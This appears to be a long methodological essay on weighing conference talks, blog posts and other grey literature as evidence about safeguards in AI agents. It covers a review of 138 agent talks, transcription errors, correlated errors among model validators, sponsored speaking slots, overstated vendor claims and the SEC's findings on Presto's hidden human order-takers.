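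Among the respondents who thought best of blogs, 71 percent rated reasoning extremely important, and none gave that rating to an account of how the writer collected data. Everyone in the most sceptical group rated empirical data highly. The groups are small, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that the disagreement continues because readers look for different things, and a good post gives plenty of reasons but usually no method.

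Rainer and Williams turned the answers and earlier work into a checklist of 61 questions. The questions include whether the writer has a vested interest, whether an anecdote includes concrete details, and whether reasons, experience or data support each claim. They deliberately provide no scores or threshold, because scoring would fix too early how much weight to give such different kinds of support. Without a threshold, half a point would not decide a case like Bowtie's slides, but two reviewers with the same completed checklist could make opposite decisions.

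They also point out that the researchers' own comments resembled blog posts. Many were bare assertions, and only one of the 44 respondents referred to any research. The comparison is slightly unfair, since few people write a reasoned case in a comment box, but it shows that surveys, an accepted research method in software engineering, also collect unsupported opinion.

### Where the disagreement matters

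The most visible difference is in what reviewers count. Suppose researchers find 5 studies and 40 talks on approval steps for agents, and 2 of the studies and 30 of the talks recommend them. Reviewers who pool the sources would report that 32 of 45, or 71 percent, recommend approval steps, though nearly all of those 32 are talks. Kitchenham and colleagues would treat the 40 talks together as one study, so the count would be 3 studies out of 6, with a note that 30 of the 40 talks made the recommendation.

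Their method is better, because talks are seldom independent of one another. In the test-automation review, two sources contained a similar graph of the return on investment, and posts often don't cite what they borrow. A safeguard could appear in thirty talks because thirty teams found it useful or because they all read the same vendor's guide. The 2019 chapter shows grey and formal sources separately in its chart of the test-automation factors, which Kitchenham and colleagues call a much better presentation. They think the two views "can easily be reconciled". Separate counts would still show the two factors that appeared only in grey sources.

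The two camps also grade confidence differently. Multivocal reviewers usually assess sources one by one. De Angelis and Lonetti also have each reviewer record how sure they are of each rating. In their worked example, a third reviewer steps in when agreement between the first two falls below 0.85. This is useful for vague sources, but it measures only the reviewers' certainty. They can be sure that a speaker was clear and well qualified even when what the speaker said was false.

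Kitchenham and colleagues grade the body of posts as a whole. In the later lecture, they call it an opinion survey "without any valid sampling process" and want researchers to synthesise it separately from the studies. The description also fits a set of talks, so talks cannot be used to estimate how common a safeguard is.

A single talk may still count as evidence. Rainer and Williams describe Claes Wohlin's ranking of seven sources of information, in which only the top four count as evidence. Those four include statements from trustworthy witnesses and from expert witnesses. An engineer who built an agent can be an expert witness to its design, but whether she is also a trustworthy one depends partly on what she stands to gain.

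Kitchenham and colleagues argue that a review should make recommendations for industry only if it includes rigorous field studies or large, realistic evaluations. By that standard, the grey sources in the test-automation review did not justify its checklist for managers. Researchers with forty talks as evidence could report that builders use approval steps, and the reasons they give, but could not advise other companies to adopt those steps. Garousi and colleagues accept much of this, and say that grey evidence can complement conventional empirical data but can't replace it.

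The remaining disagreement is largely about what to call the project. Whether researchers call it a multivocal review or a survey of talks, they will search for recordings, code what the speakers say and keep the quotations. "Survey of talks" is more informative because readers will know what kind of material to expect. The name doesn't affect the answer if the question is only whether any company has deployed a certain safeguard.

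### Looking at the system instead

A talk can be well reasoned and still misdescribe the system. In *Defeasible Argumentation of Software Architectures*, Cañete-Valdeón, Ruiz-Cortés and Toro examined how engineers at Twitter and eBay defended their designs in public interviews, articles and blog posts. The engineers typically described one thing the system could do, showed that this met a requirement, and concluded that the whole system met it. Twitter's engineers, for example, followed a single query from arrival to reply to explain how a new search component had cut delays to a third and halved the load on its servers.

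Such a conclusion is provisional, because another case may overturn it. Cañete-Valdeón and colleagues therefore list questions for a listener to ask. If a speaker shows a refund request that waits until a manager approves it, a listener could ask whether the money can be paid out by another route, what happens when the approval service is down, and whether the wait causes harm, such as late refunds for customers in need. The speaker may not know the answers, but someone with the code could probably settle the first two questions in an afternoon.

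The case for inspection is strongest when the claim is about how one named system works. The harness can do only what its code and settings allow, even in situations the speaker has never seen. Logs record how often each thing happened, while a speaker can offer only an impression. A second examiner can repeat the check and get the same answer. Suppose a speaker says that a person approves every refund, but the code lets refunds under $20 through without approval, and 6,000 of the 10,000 refunds in last month's log have no approval attached. The claim would be false, however expert the speaker.

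The speaker may have made an honest mistake, for example if a colleague added the rule after launch. Kitchenham and colleagues cite research by Devanbu and others, who found that practitioners form their beliefs mainly from personal experience, and that these beliefs do not necessarily match the evidence from actual projects. Reading the log will reveal a mistake of this kind, which a checklist for judging speakers would miss.

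The materials a researcher can inspect vary in their quality as evidence. A product manual, like a talk, is the company's own account. It is usually more precise than a talk and may carry a version number, but its writer could also have described a plan rather than the deployed system. Code is better evidence if it is the code actually running, with the settings the company uses. Even a complete log can show that a manager clicked "approve" after four seconds, but not whether the manager read the request or why the company chose $20 as the limit. The engineer is still the better source for the company's reasons, and her talk may also help an examiner decide which part of the code to read first.

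The main limit on examining systems directly is access. Most of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index are fully closed source, even though the public can use them. An agent that an insurer runs for its own staff is usually even harder to examine, because outsiders can't even try it. The agents with public code are mostly coding tools, so a researcher who studied only those would learn a lot about sandboxes on programmers' laptops but very little about safeguards for refunds or insurance claims. For most internal agents, the builder's account is the only one available. Preferring logs to talks is sensible when both exist, but it doesn't justify discarding a talk when the logs are unavailable.

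Some companies will give a researcher access under an agreement. Kitchenham and colleagues note that field studies often use internal emails, memos and minutes to check other data, and a researcher could use approval logs in the same way. Readers could not repeat the check, so they would have to trust the researcher instead of the speaker. Trusting the researcher is usually better, as long as the company has no say in what the researcher publishes.

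## What 138 conference talks on agents reported, and how they were read

Su and colleagues published their review of recorded talks on AI agents in March 2026. They asked why companies adopt agents, how builders structure them and which technologies they use. Speakers mentioned safeguards in passing, but the review did not treat them as a separate subject. The researchers used language models for most of the reading, so the findings depend partly on how accurately software transcribed and summarised the talks.

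### From recordings to findings

Su and colleagues collected 234 public talks released between September 2024 and September 2025. To qualify, a talk had to be given in English by a practitioner or industry researcher, at a conference with at least five earlier editions, and the full recording had to be free online. Four authors then reviewed the transcripts in pairs, with a final judge to settle disagreements, and kept 138.

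The abstract gives the figure of 138 talks, but the introduction and the list of contributions say that the findings rest on 234. The larger figure is probably left over from an earlier draft, but it overstates the evidence because the authors excluded 96 of those talks, or 41 percent.

Scripts downloaded each video, extracted the audio and passed it to Whisper-XXL, a packaged version of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. The authors say they also checked the transcripts manually, but not how closely.

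A reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, then extracted statements about motives, coordination, workflows and technologies. Some transcripts were too long for the model, so software gave it only the passages that looked relevant. This selection can miss a caveat, for example when a speaker describes an approval step and mentions half an hour later that it is switched off. The transcripts averaged about 4,000 words, so the problem probably affected few of them.

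Three more models each checked the first model's output against the original transcript segments, looking for overstated or invented claims. Each model agreed or disagreed with each finding and added comments. A finding was kept if at least two of the three agreed. Two authors then reviewed the remaining findings.

### What speakers said about safeguards

Five of the findings concern safeguards fairly directly.

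| What speakers reported | Kind of safeguard | What a reader still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout, which starts with simple tasks and gradually widens the agent's autonomy | Permission, loosened over time | Who decides to loosen it, and on what evidence |
| Policy-driven safeguards that detect failures and keep agents compliant | Unclear | Whether code enforces the policy or a prompt only states it |
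| A central control plane that enforces policies and supports auditing | Permission and monitoring | Whether agents can bypass it, and whether anyone reads the records |
| Registries and access controls between groups of agents | Permission | Which tools and data they cover |
| Fixed workflows in place of open-ended autonomy | Permission | Whether code or a prompt fixes the order of the steps |

The account of staged rollout is the most informative because it explains why teams worked this way. Slow responses, invented answers and errors had damaged users' confidence, so teams began with simple tasks, tested thoroughly and used feedback from production before they gave the agent more freedom. If a company keeps to this plan, a talk about its agent will understate how much freedom the agent has a year later.

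Su and colleagues recommend investing in a control plane, a central layer of software that manages many agents at once, much like the gateway in Bowtie's slides. They also recommend defined roles, audits and compliance procedures. This advice is sensible, but they don't compare companies with and without a control plane. They write that agents "perform better when you design them around clear task decomposition", but talks alone can't support that claim about effectiveness.

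The findings on autonomy are harder to reconcile. One is that fixed workflows suit predictable tasks, while highly autonomous behaviour is linked with unpredictable work. Another is that autonomous flows suit well-bounded tasks better than uncertain, open-ended ones. Speakers may have disagreed or meant different things by autonomy, but readers can't tell which because the article doesn't identify the talks behind each finding.

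"Fixed" may also be too strong a word. According to the review, many businesses use predefined prompts to set the steps of a workflow and their order, and a model can skip a step that only a prompt requires.

The findings include neither human approval nor sandboxes, two common safeguards. The "supervisors" in the review are other agents. The researchers' questions were about architecture, and the first model extracted material to answer them, so the findings could omit approval prompts even if speakers mentioned them.

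The article also doesn't state how many talks are in each group of supporting talks, which it identifies only by a code from G1 to G49. "Many systems" could therefore mean 15 talks or 100. It notes that talks may favour "successful or vendor-driven cases", but doesn't record what speakers or their employers sell. It also doesn't compare any speaker's account with the system described.

An online appendix supplies some of the missing information. Su and colleagues say it includes the mapping from groups to talks, so a reader could count the talks behind each finding and look up the speakers' employers. They also list transcripts, scripts, the codebook and a longer account of the method. They do not list a record of commercial interests or an examination of the agents themselves.

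### Misheard names

The clearest errors are in the list of frameworks, the software libraries for building agents. The list includes LangGraph, a real product, and "Line Graph" and "Land Graph", which are almost certainly the same product. "Pedantic AI" is probably Pydantic AI. The language models include a "Forward mini", perhaps because a speaker said "four-o mini", short for GPT-4o mini. All these wrong names sound like the right ones, so they probably come from the speech recogniser.

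The errors have little effect on the findings on safeguards, none of which depends on a framework's name. They would distort a count of frameworks, though, because they split LangGraph's mentions across three entries. A manual check, three validators and two authors all missed them.

Conference talks are difficult for speech recognisers to transcribe. *Do Slides Help?* (Sinhamahapatra and Niehues, 2025) tested an older version of Whisper on two sets of five talks from a 2022 computational linguistics conference. Whisper's overall error rate was 9 percent on one set and 13 percent on the other, which would mean roughly 350 to 540 errors in a 4,000-word transcript. It missed 25 and 46 percent, respectively, of the specialised terms, defined as words absent from a large collection of general talks.

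Speech recognisers struggle with specialised terms mainly because the terms are rare. One recogniser tested in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) missed 1.5 percent of common words in recorded human speech and 32.9 percent of very rare ones. Recognisers also tend to replace an unfamiliar term with ordinary words. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) gives the example of the programming keyword "async" coming out as "a sink". The name of a new agent framework poses the same problem, since it may hardly appear in the recordings a recogniser learned from.

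Newer speech recognition systems are better, but they still vary a lot. On *VoiceCodeBench* (2026), a test of technical strings such as commands and file paths, the best of 19 systems transcribed 91.8 percent exactly and the worst 33.9 percent. The system with the fewest errors overall came twelfth on these strings, so a low general error rate is weak evidence that a system transcribes them correctly. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports that 94.9 to 99.5 percent of specialist terms were recognised across 15 industries, but this was on the developer's own internal test.

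Transcription accuracy depends on the recogniser's settings as well as the choice of recogniser. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) put a filter in front of Whisper that dropped apparent silence, and its error rate on whispered English rose from 10 to 51 percent. Conference speakers rarely whisper, but the result is a good reason to publish the settings along with the transcripts.

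Organisers also get names wrong in their transcripts. The *Review ledger*, the AI Engineer conference's public record of its transcript checks, lists 30 talks, several by engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI. In two transcripts, the organisers had to change "Cloud" to "Claude", Anthropic's model, throughout. None of the 30 has had a full review yet. Several transcripts also identify a speaker only as "Guest", so someone coding the talks could easily credit a builder with another person's remark.

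For a study of safeguards, misheard small words are more worrying than misheard names. "The agent can issue refunds" and "the agent can't issue refunds" sound very similar in fast speech. A reader would wonder about a misheard name like "Land Graph", but both versions of the refund sentence make sense, so a reader of the transcript would have no reason to suspect an error.

Two methods can reduce these errors with little effort. Sinhamahapatra and Niehues trained a recogniser to use the slides, and it made about a third fewer errors than the baseline, both on all words and on specialised terms. Reviewers could also run a second recogniser and listen again wherever the two transcripts differ. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, 54 percent of the words that one recogniser missed were transcribed correctly by at least one of two others.

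### Why the validators could not catch these errors

The validators in the agent review compared a summary with a transcript. Suppose a speaker says "LangGraph", the speech recogniser writes "Land Graph", and the first model lists Land Graph as a framework. A validator should approve the summary because it matches the transcript, and a better validator would do so even more reliably. A model might know the real product and flag the error, but its task was to compare two texts.

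False statements by speakers also pass validation. If an engineer wrongly says that a person approves every refund, the transcript and summary can both record the claim accurately, and all three validators would then agree on a false finding.

| Where the error arises | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's account | "A person approves every refund", but small ones go through without approval | Code, settings and payment logs |
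| Transcription | "Can't" becomes "can" | The recording, and sometimes the slides |
| Extraction | The speaker plans a control plane, and the model reports that the company has one | The transcript |
| Grouping | The model puts a spending limit and an approval step under one heading | The quotations behind the heading |

The validators were useful mainly for catching extraction errors, which are common enough to deserve a check because speakers often move between describing what a system does and what they hope it will do.

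### How reliable model coders and validators are

A majority vote among models may catch fewer errors than expected, even errors of extraction. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most models accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19 percent of the invalid feedback. If a first model extracted 1,000 statements from talks and 75 were wrong, a vote at that rate would remove 14 of the wrong ones and leave 61.

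Judging feedback on code differs from comparing a summary with a transcript, and may well be harder. The models are also at least a generation old. But the problem is relevant to any vote among validators that tend to agree. Jain and colleagues got better results by rejecting an item whenever four of the 14 models objected, which caught 31 percent of the invalid feedback and kept 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. With three validators, the equivalent would be to send an item to a person after a single objection.

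Models also make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with judges that chose the better of two answers. They estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth from the number of judges, *n*, and the average correlation between their errors, *ρ*:

`effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)`

The more correlated three judges' errors are, the fewer independent judges they are equivalent to, down to one if the correlation is perfect. For three leading models from different companies, the correlation was 0.56, so the panel was equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Each judge was right about 92 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been wrong on just under 2 percent of the pairs. It was wrong on 6.7 percent, only slightly better than the roughly 8 percent for one judge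 alone.

Choosing validators from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models whether or not they came from the same company. Shared errors could also weaken a technique that some speakers in the agent review recommended, in which several evaluators judge an agent's work and the system combines their verdicts.

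*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to coding talks. Three trained people and five models applied a list of 72 codes to 2,560 messages from conversations between teachers and an AI assistant. The study measured agreement between two coders as the number of codes they shared divided by the number that either had used. If one coder marks a talk "approval" and "sandbox" and another marks it "approval" and "logging", they share one of three codes and score 0.33. People scored 0.52 with one another and 0.30 with the models.

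Agreement among the models was a weak predictor of which codes human coders would assign. When three of the five models agreed on a code, human coders had also assigned it only 31 percent of the time, and when all five agreed, the figure was still only 63 percent. An education researcher who compared sets of codes without knowing their source preferred the human set in 51.5 percent of decided cases and the model's in 48.5 percent, a difference well within what chance could produce. This result rests on one expert's judgement, but it shows that disagreement with human coders does not by itself prove a model wrong.

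Models did well on codes that were clear from the wording, such as grading, and badly on several that depended on a teacher's unstated purpose. A model should therefore easily find the word "sandbox" in a talk about agents. But speakers often only imply whether the sandbox is in use, planned or optional, so a person needs to check the model's answer on that point.

Models also miss things. Of the codes that the human coders used, 32 percent were not assigned by any model. In the agent review, the validators received only what the first model had extracted, so their votes could not add a safeguard it had missed.

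The choice of model matters too. In the expert's comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 was level with the best of the three human coders, while GPT-4o ranked below all three. Su and colleagues don't name their four models, so it is hard to tell which result applies better to their work.

Disagreement between models can be informative, and a simple vote discards much of that information. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had pairs of models debate the differences in their coding of four datasets. Coding was more accurate when the list of codes was shorter, and also when the debates were intense and unresolved. The validators' comments in the agent review may therefore be more useful than their votes.

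People could also simply have listened to the talks. At a normal speaking pace, 138 talks of 4,000 words last about 60 hours, so two people could have heard them all in a working week. Hand-coding even a random sample of 20 recordings would have given an estimate of how much the models had missed or misread.

### The earlier study of 5,677 talks

Three of the same researchers had already used one model for extraction and three validators on a much larger collection. *Emerging Trends in Software Architecture from the Practitioner's Perspective* (Su, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) started with 16,778 talks given between 2020 and 2024 and kept 5,677 about software architecture. The models processed only the titles, and the first model extracted the technology, the talk's purpose and the context from each one.

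A talk's title is very thin evidence about a safeguard, because it may mention a security gateway without showing whether the gateway is running or what it blocks. More than half of the titles, 2,945, fell under "introduction and overview", and only 299 under security. There are fewer transcripts, 138, but they are much better evidence about agents.

The earlier study is more informative about the validators because it includes detailed figures. The validators agreed with the first model in 24 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the validator and the question. Human experts reviewed samples of the disagreements and sided with the first model in 75 to 90 percent of them. From these results, Su and colleagues calculated an overall accuracy that was mostly above 90 percent.

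That calculation counts an answer as correct whenever a validator approved it. This is a mistake, because in the results for context, the first model gave a single set of 5,677 answers but has a reported accuracy of 84, 94 or 96 percent, depending on the validator.

| Validator | Answers it disputed | Share of these that experts judged wrong | Estimated errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4,308 | 20.9% | 900 |
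| Mistral | 2,544 | 12.5% | 319 |
| Llama | 1,056 | 19.1% | 201 |

If Qwen's objections exposed about 900 wrong answers, and Mistral and Llama together disputed at most 520 of them, then both models approved at least 380. Those answers would have passed the two-of-three rule that the group later applied to agent talks. The estimate is rough because the experts checked only samples, but it comes from the group's own data and is consistent with the findings of Jain and colleagues.

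Another result suggests that the models applied some categories too broadly. When they sorted 450 technologies by the stages of software development in which teams use them, they assigned 99 percent to monitoring, so the category can't distinguish a monitoring tool from a database. A study of agents that coded safeguards as loosely would report monitoring almost everywhere.

All four models were small by current standards, with 7.6 to 14.8 billion parameters, and they had only a few words to read. Stronger models given whole transcripts should do better. People could test this by checking a sample of the answers that the validators approved, as well as those they disputed.

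### What the five-edition rule leaves out

The requirement of five earlier editions is reasonable, because organisers of a long-running conference have a reputation to protect, while a first-time event may accept almost any speaker. But an annual conference with five earlier editions by 2025 must have begun by 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so the rule excludes every annual conference founded because of language-model agents. A newer series could qualify only if it held several editions a year and Su and colleagues counted each one.

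They cite strong attendance at newly established agent conferences as a reason for their study, but their selection rule excludes those conferences. A summit on MCP, like the one in Bengaluru, could hardly qualify, since Anthropic released the protocol only in November 2024. People who work on how agents connect to tools, and on what goes wrong when they do, are especially likely to speak at such an event. They also cite the 720 agent sessions at Amazon's conference, which took place after their collection period ended.

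A conference's age is also a poor substitute for scrutiny, because a cloud company's annual sales event can easily meet an age requirement. In the earlier study, events run by Amazon, Alibaba and Google supplied 2,477 of the 5,677 talks, or 44 percent. The article on agents doesn't name its conferences, but it cites the earlier study for its selection criteria, so the two probably share some conferences.

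Requiring a free, complete recording probably also excludes some useful talks. Reviewers need something to inspect, but a company may be less willing to release a recording in which its engineer describes a failure. The Airbnb talk on guardrails would not meet this requirement.

It would be better to judge each talk by whether the speaker built or ran a particular agent, and to record the age and owner of the conference separately. Reviewers could then check whether speakers at old and new conferences describe the same safeguards.

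## Self-promotion and selection: how far they distort the picture

Perfect transcripts would remove only some of the errors in a review of agent talks. Builders who give talks differ from those who don't, and most speakers gain something if their system looks good. Su and colleagues acknowledge both problems but don't estimate their size.

The distortion has several causes. Organisers choose the speakers, sponsors buy slots, and employers decide what their staff may say. Failed projects seldom lead to talks. Speakers sometimes describe plans as if they were running systems, and sometimes they are sincerely wrong. These causes need different remedies. An anonymous interview may get round an employer's restrictions, for example, but an engineer who is sincerely wrong will repeat the mistake in that interview too.

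### Who gets a slot

Sponsored speaking is easy to document because organisers publish their terms. AI Engineer's *Call for Speakers*, a form for companies that sponsored its 2025 World's Fair in San Francisco, lists the sessions included at each sponsorship level. Platinum sponsors get a talk on one of the main breakout stages, while Diamond sponsors get a keynote, a breakout talk, a workshop and six smaller sessions.

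Another organiser, GenerationAI, printed its prices in a prospectus for sponsors, *The Leading Series of LLM x GenAI Conferences 2025*. A 15-minute keynote is part of a €50,000 package in Singapore, New York or London and a €75,000 package in Paris. The next package down, at €30,000 or €50,000, includes a breakout talk. Sponsors also get a booth and a list of attendees, so these aren't prices for the talk alone. But GenerationAI promises sponsors "hundreds of qualified leads", and a company that pays for leads will want its talk to produce them. Smaller events sell slots too. AI Tinkerers, a network of local meetups for builders, offers sponsorship of a single event from $5,000 on its *Sponsors* page, with an optional five-minute talk or demo.

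A sponsored talk can still be informative. AI Engineer reviews sponsored sessions, doesn't guarantee acceptance, and promises to reject talks that "simply shill your company product". GenerationAI requires its programme chair to approve main-stage talks. These checks probably remove the most obvious advertising, but that makes the remaining advertising harder to recognise.

AI Engineer recommends that sponsors bring a customer or partner to speak for them or alongside them. To a researcher coding the talk, that customer looks like an independent user, so the coding form's field for commercial interest should also record who paid for the slot. The conference programme sometimes shows which sessions are sponsored. AI Engineer's schedule for its 2026 fair, for example, labels some workshop tracks as sponsor tracks.

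Reviewers could also look for sessions that exclude sellers. One track at the 2025 fair had only users as speakers, meaning people "who aren't trying to sell you products from their employer". The organisers evidently expected some selling on the other tracks, even though they had banned pitches.

Sometimes the abstract alone shows that a talk is promoting a product. MLOps Community's *Agents in Production 2025* (2025) lists the talks from an event for people who run machine-learning systems. The abstract for Krista Opsahl-Ong's talk, "Advancing the Cost-Quality Frontier in Agentic AI", begins with companies whose agent projects stall over endless prompt changes and rising costs. It then introduces Agent Bricks, a new platform from the software company Databricks, which "solves these pain points". The rest of the talk was to cover what the product is, how to get started with it, and some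 of the research behind it.

The abstract doesn't mention any particular customer's agent. Reviewers who want descriptions of deployed agents should leave the talk out unless the recording describes one. The abstract of a neighbouring talk names Databricks as a sponsor, so the company also had an interest in the event.

Yet some speakers at the same event were candid. Edward Upton of Asteroid AI offered lessons from "consequential agent failures", and Colin McNamara of AlwaysCool.ai wrote of his team's monitoring work, "We're not claiming to have it all figured out". Reviewers would lose useful material if they excluded every talk from a sponsored event.

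The host's influence is stronger at a vendor's own event. 8th Light reports that nearly every speaker at LangChain's 2026 conference described the host's product LangSmith, or an equivalent, as mandatory. Agreement among speakers chosen by a company that sells monitoring software is weak evidence that monitoring is essential, though it may well be. 8th Light also has a commercial interest, since its account ends by inviting readers to book its consulting services.

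Vendors see more agents than most people do. In the abstract for *Patterns of successful AI agents*, Google Cloud offers lessons from "hundreds of agents", including the use of human checkpoints, and promises "no hype". A listener can't tell how Google Cloud chose those agents or what it counted as success, which makes the large number less impressive.

### What companies leave out

Many employers review a talk before an engineer can give it. Outsiders can't see what the company removed, so they can't measure how much the review changed the talk. A company has an obvious reason to remove an account of an approval step that failed. But a review can also make a talk more accurate. For example, a lawyer might ask an engineer to prove that the agent "cannot" issue a refund, and if she can't, she might have to say that it "is designed not to".

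Talks underrepresent failed projects, even without censorship. A company that abandons an agent has little to present, and the people who built it move on to other work. When speakers do describe failures, they usually describe the fix as well.

At the LangChain conference, according to 8th Light, an engineer from the ride-hailing company Lyft described testing an agent with a language model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 90 percent of these simulated conversations but did badly with real riders, who were impatient and answered in one or two words. Lyft then trained the simulated customer on real riders' messages. Monday.com, which makes work-management software, described a second version of its agent that had more than 20 tools for each product area and failed. A third version has replaced it.

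These accounts are valuable because they explain why a reasonable design didn't work. But both come from companies that kept their agents in use. A company that shut down its refund agent after a costly mistake might know more about the weaknesses of approval steps than any of these speakers, but it is much less likely to send a speaker.

In medicine, grey literature often corrects this kind of bias. Reviewers search trial registers, regulators' files, theses and conference abstracts for disappointing results missing from journals, and what they find often lowers their estimate of a treatment's benefit. This works because researchers register many trials before they know the outcome, and because drug companies have to give regulators their unfavourable results too.

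Builders of agents generally have no such duty. They decide whether to give a talk after they know how the project went. Adding talks to a review of academic papers could therefore increase the bias towards success, even though adding unpublished trials to a medical review would reduce it. Talks and unpublished trials are both called "grey literature", so the label doesn't indicate which effect a source will have.

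### Promises and measured results

Medicine also has well-documented cases in which outside studies contradicted a company's own claims. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares expected and measured benefits in software development, clinical note-writing and clinical decisions. Three of its medical cases start from a company's published figure.

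| Product | Company's figure | Outside study |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's DAX Copilot, which drafts notes from consultations | 5 minutes saved per encounter | Time spent on notes fell by 1.7 percent, a difference well within what chance could produce |
| Epic's model for predicting sepsis | Ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76 to 83 percent of the time | 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 |
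| IBM's Watson for Oncology | Agreed with specialists in up to 96 percent of lung cancer cases | Agreed in 48.9 percent of colon cancer cases, or 65.8 percent on a looser definition |

Every result is worse than the company's figure, but the comparisons are uneven. Microsoft's five minutes covered the whole encounter, while the trial of 238 physicians measured only time spent in the note. The physicians used the tools in only about a third of visits, so the result shows the effect of offering the tools more than of using them. Watson's two figures concern different cancers. The sepsis comparison is the cleanest, with 38,455 hospital stays in the outside study, but Epic's model only predicts risk and is not an agent.

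Lobentanzer also selected studies for the strength of their evidence, not at random, so we can't tell from these cases how often companies exaggerate or by how much on average. In one study in the review, programmers who used an AI assistant underestimated its benefit. They finished a standard exercise 56 percent faster but estimated a gain of only about 35 percent.

None of these cases concerns a safeguard. Exaggerated claims about safeguards could last longer, because users have fewer chances to notice the exaggeration. A physician can tell after a week that writing notes still takes up the evening, but a company whose approval step misses half of the wrong refunds may never find out, because nobody reviews the refunds that staff approved.

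Marketing can also describe a feature accurately but still mislead people about how it works for users. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) collected 102 consumer products marketed as AI agents and sorted their advertised uses into operating other software, creating things such as slides, and giving research or advice. They then watched 31 people who had never used an agent try OpenAI's Operator, since absorbed into ChatGPT, and a similar product, Manus. Each person had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides.

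The results were milder than the title suggests. Most participants largely completed their tasks, and many were impressed. But Shome and colleagues had chosen tasks they knew were simple and feasible, and 14 of the 31 people still ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. They tested only two of the 102 products, so their study can't show what share of the marketing is false.

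It is more revealing about oversight. Both products let the user take over from the agent and then hand control back, and a speaker could truthfully call this a safeguard. When Operator asked people to take over to log in to a slide-making website, some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. When Operator got stuck, it generally froze without an error message, and many people didn't realise anything had gone wrong. One participant wanted "a pause button if it's going off the rails". An audience told only that users can take over would overestimate how much control these users had.

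### Sincere mistakes

People can misjudge their own work even when they have nothing to sell. Some of the best evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers and 246 real tasks they supplied from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random 50/50 draw decided whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers recorded how long they worked and typically filmed their screens.

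Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown shouldn't be read as a fact about current AI. The developers' mistake about how AI affected their own speed is a more lasting finding. They could record how long each task took, and Becker and colleagues relied on those records. But the developers misjudged how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, which they never saw.

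Claims that a safeguard is effective have the same difficulty. An engineer who says an approval step prevented fraud has to imagine what would have happened over the same months without it, and her experience of running the agent helps her little with that.

Physicians made a similar mistake in one of the studies that Lobentanzer reviewed. Of 252 physicians with AI note-writing tools, 86.5 percent thought they were spending less time on notes, but overall, the physicians' perceived savings had no association with the measured changes in their time.

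METR's second trial shows that selection can distort even a careful experiment. From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a similar study with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

METR believes the real gain was probably larger, because the study missed the people and tasks that would have shown it. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

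The people missing from this trial were mostly enthusiasts, so selection made AI look less useful than it was. Selection makes agents look better at a conference, where those missing are more likely to be people whose projects failed. A reviewer has to work out who stayed away and why to predict the direction of the bias.

Asking more people doesn't remove sincere error either. Describing a later survey on AI use, METR (2026) says the most severe problem with surveys is that respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. It still considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence because they are cheap. Talks have the same weakness and a further one, since each speaker chooses which question to answer.

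### Plans told as practice, and hidden workers

Organisers sometimes invite speakers to show systems that don't exist yet. AI Engineer's design track, for example, welcomed "not-yet-real demos" as well as talks about real products. This is harmless if the speaker makes clear whether the system is real.

Presto Automation, an American restaurant technology company whose product Presto Voice took spoken orders at drive-throughs, went further. The details come from *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American companies tell investors. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, so this is the regulator's account. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law and imposed no fine, partly because of the company's financial condition.

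Until September 2022, every unit Presto had in commercial use ran on another company's speech technology. Presto began to develop its own only in early 2022, but in its public filings it was already referring to "our technology". It also reported completion rates from the supplier without verifying them.

The second problem was that the product relied on human workers. Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed in five filings that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. But in the original version of Presto's own system, workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a worker for about 70 percent of orders.

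Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 percent. An analyst who followed the company took this to mean that no person had intervened, but Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff. A listener who hears a similar figure in a talk about agents should ask whose interventions the speaker counted.

Bias can lead companies to overstate or understate human involvement. A bank that wants to reassure its customers gains by overstating how closely people supervise its agent, while a company that sells automation gains by hiding the people. Someone who classified Presto's system from its filings would have recorded no human involvement, although a person handled every order. The workers entered the orders themselves, so they were not simply an approval step, but Presto later disclosed that they also reviewed and corrected orders.

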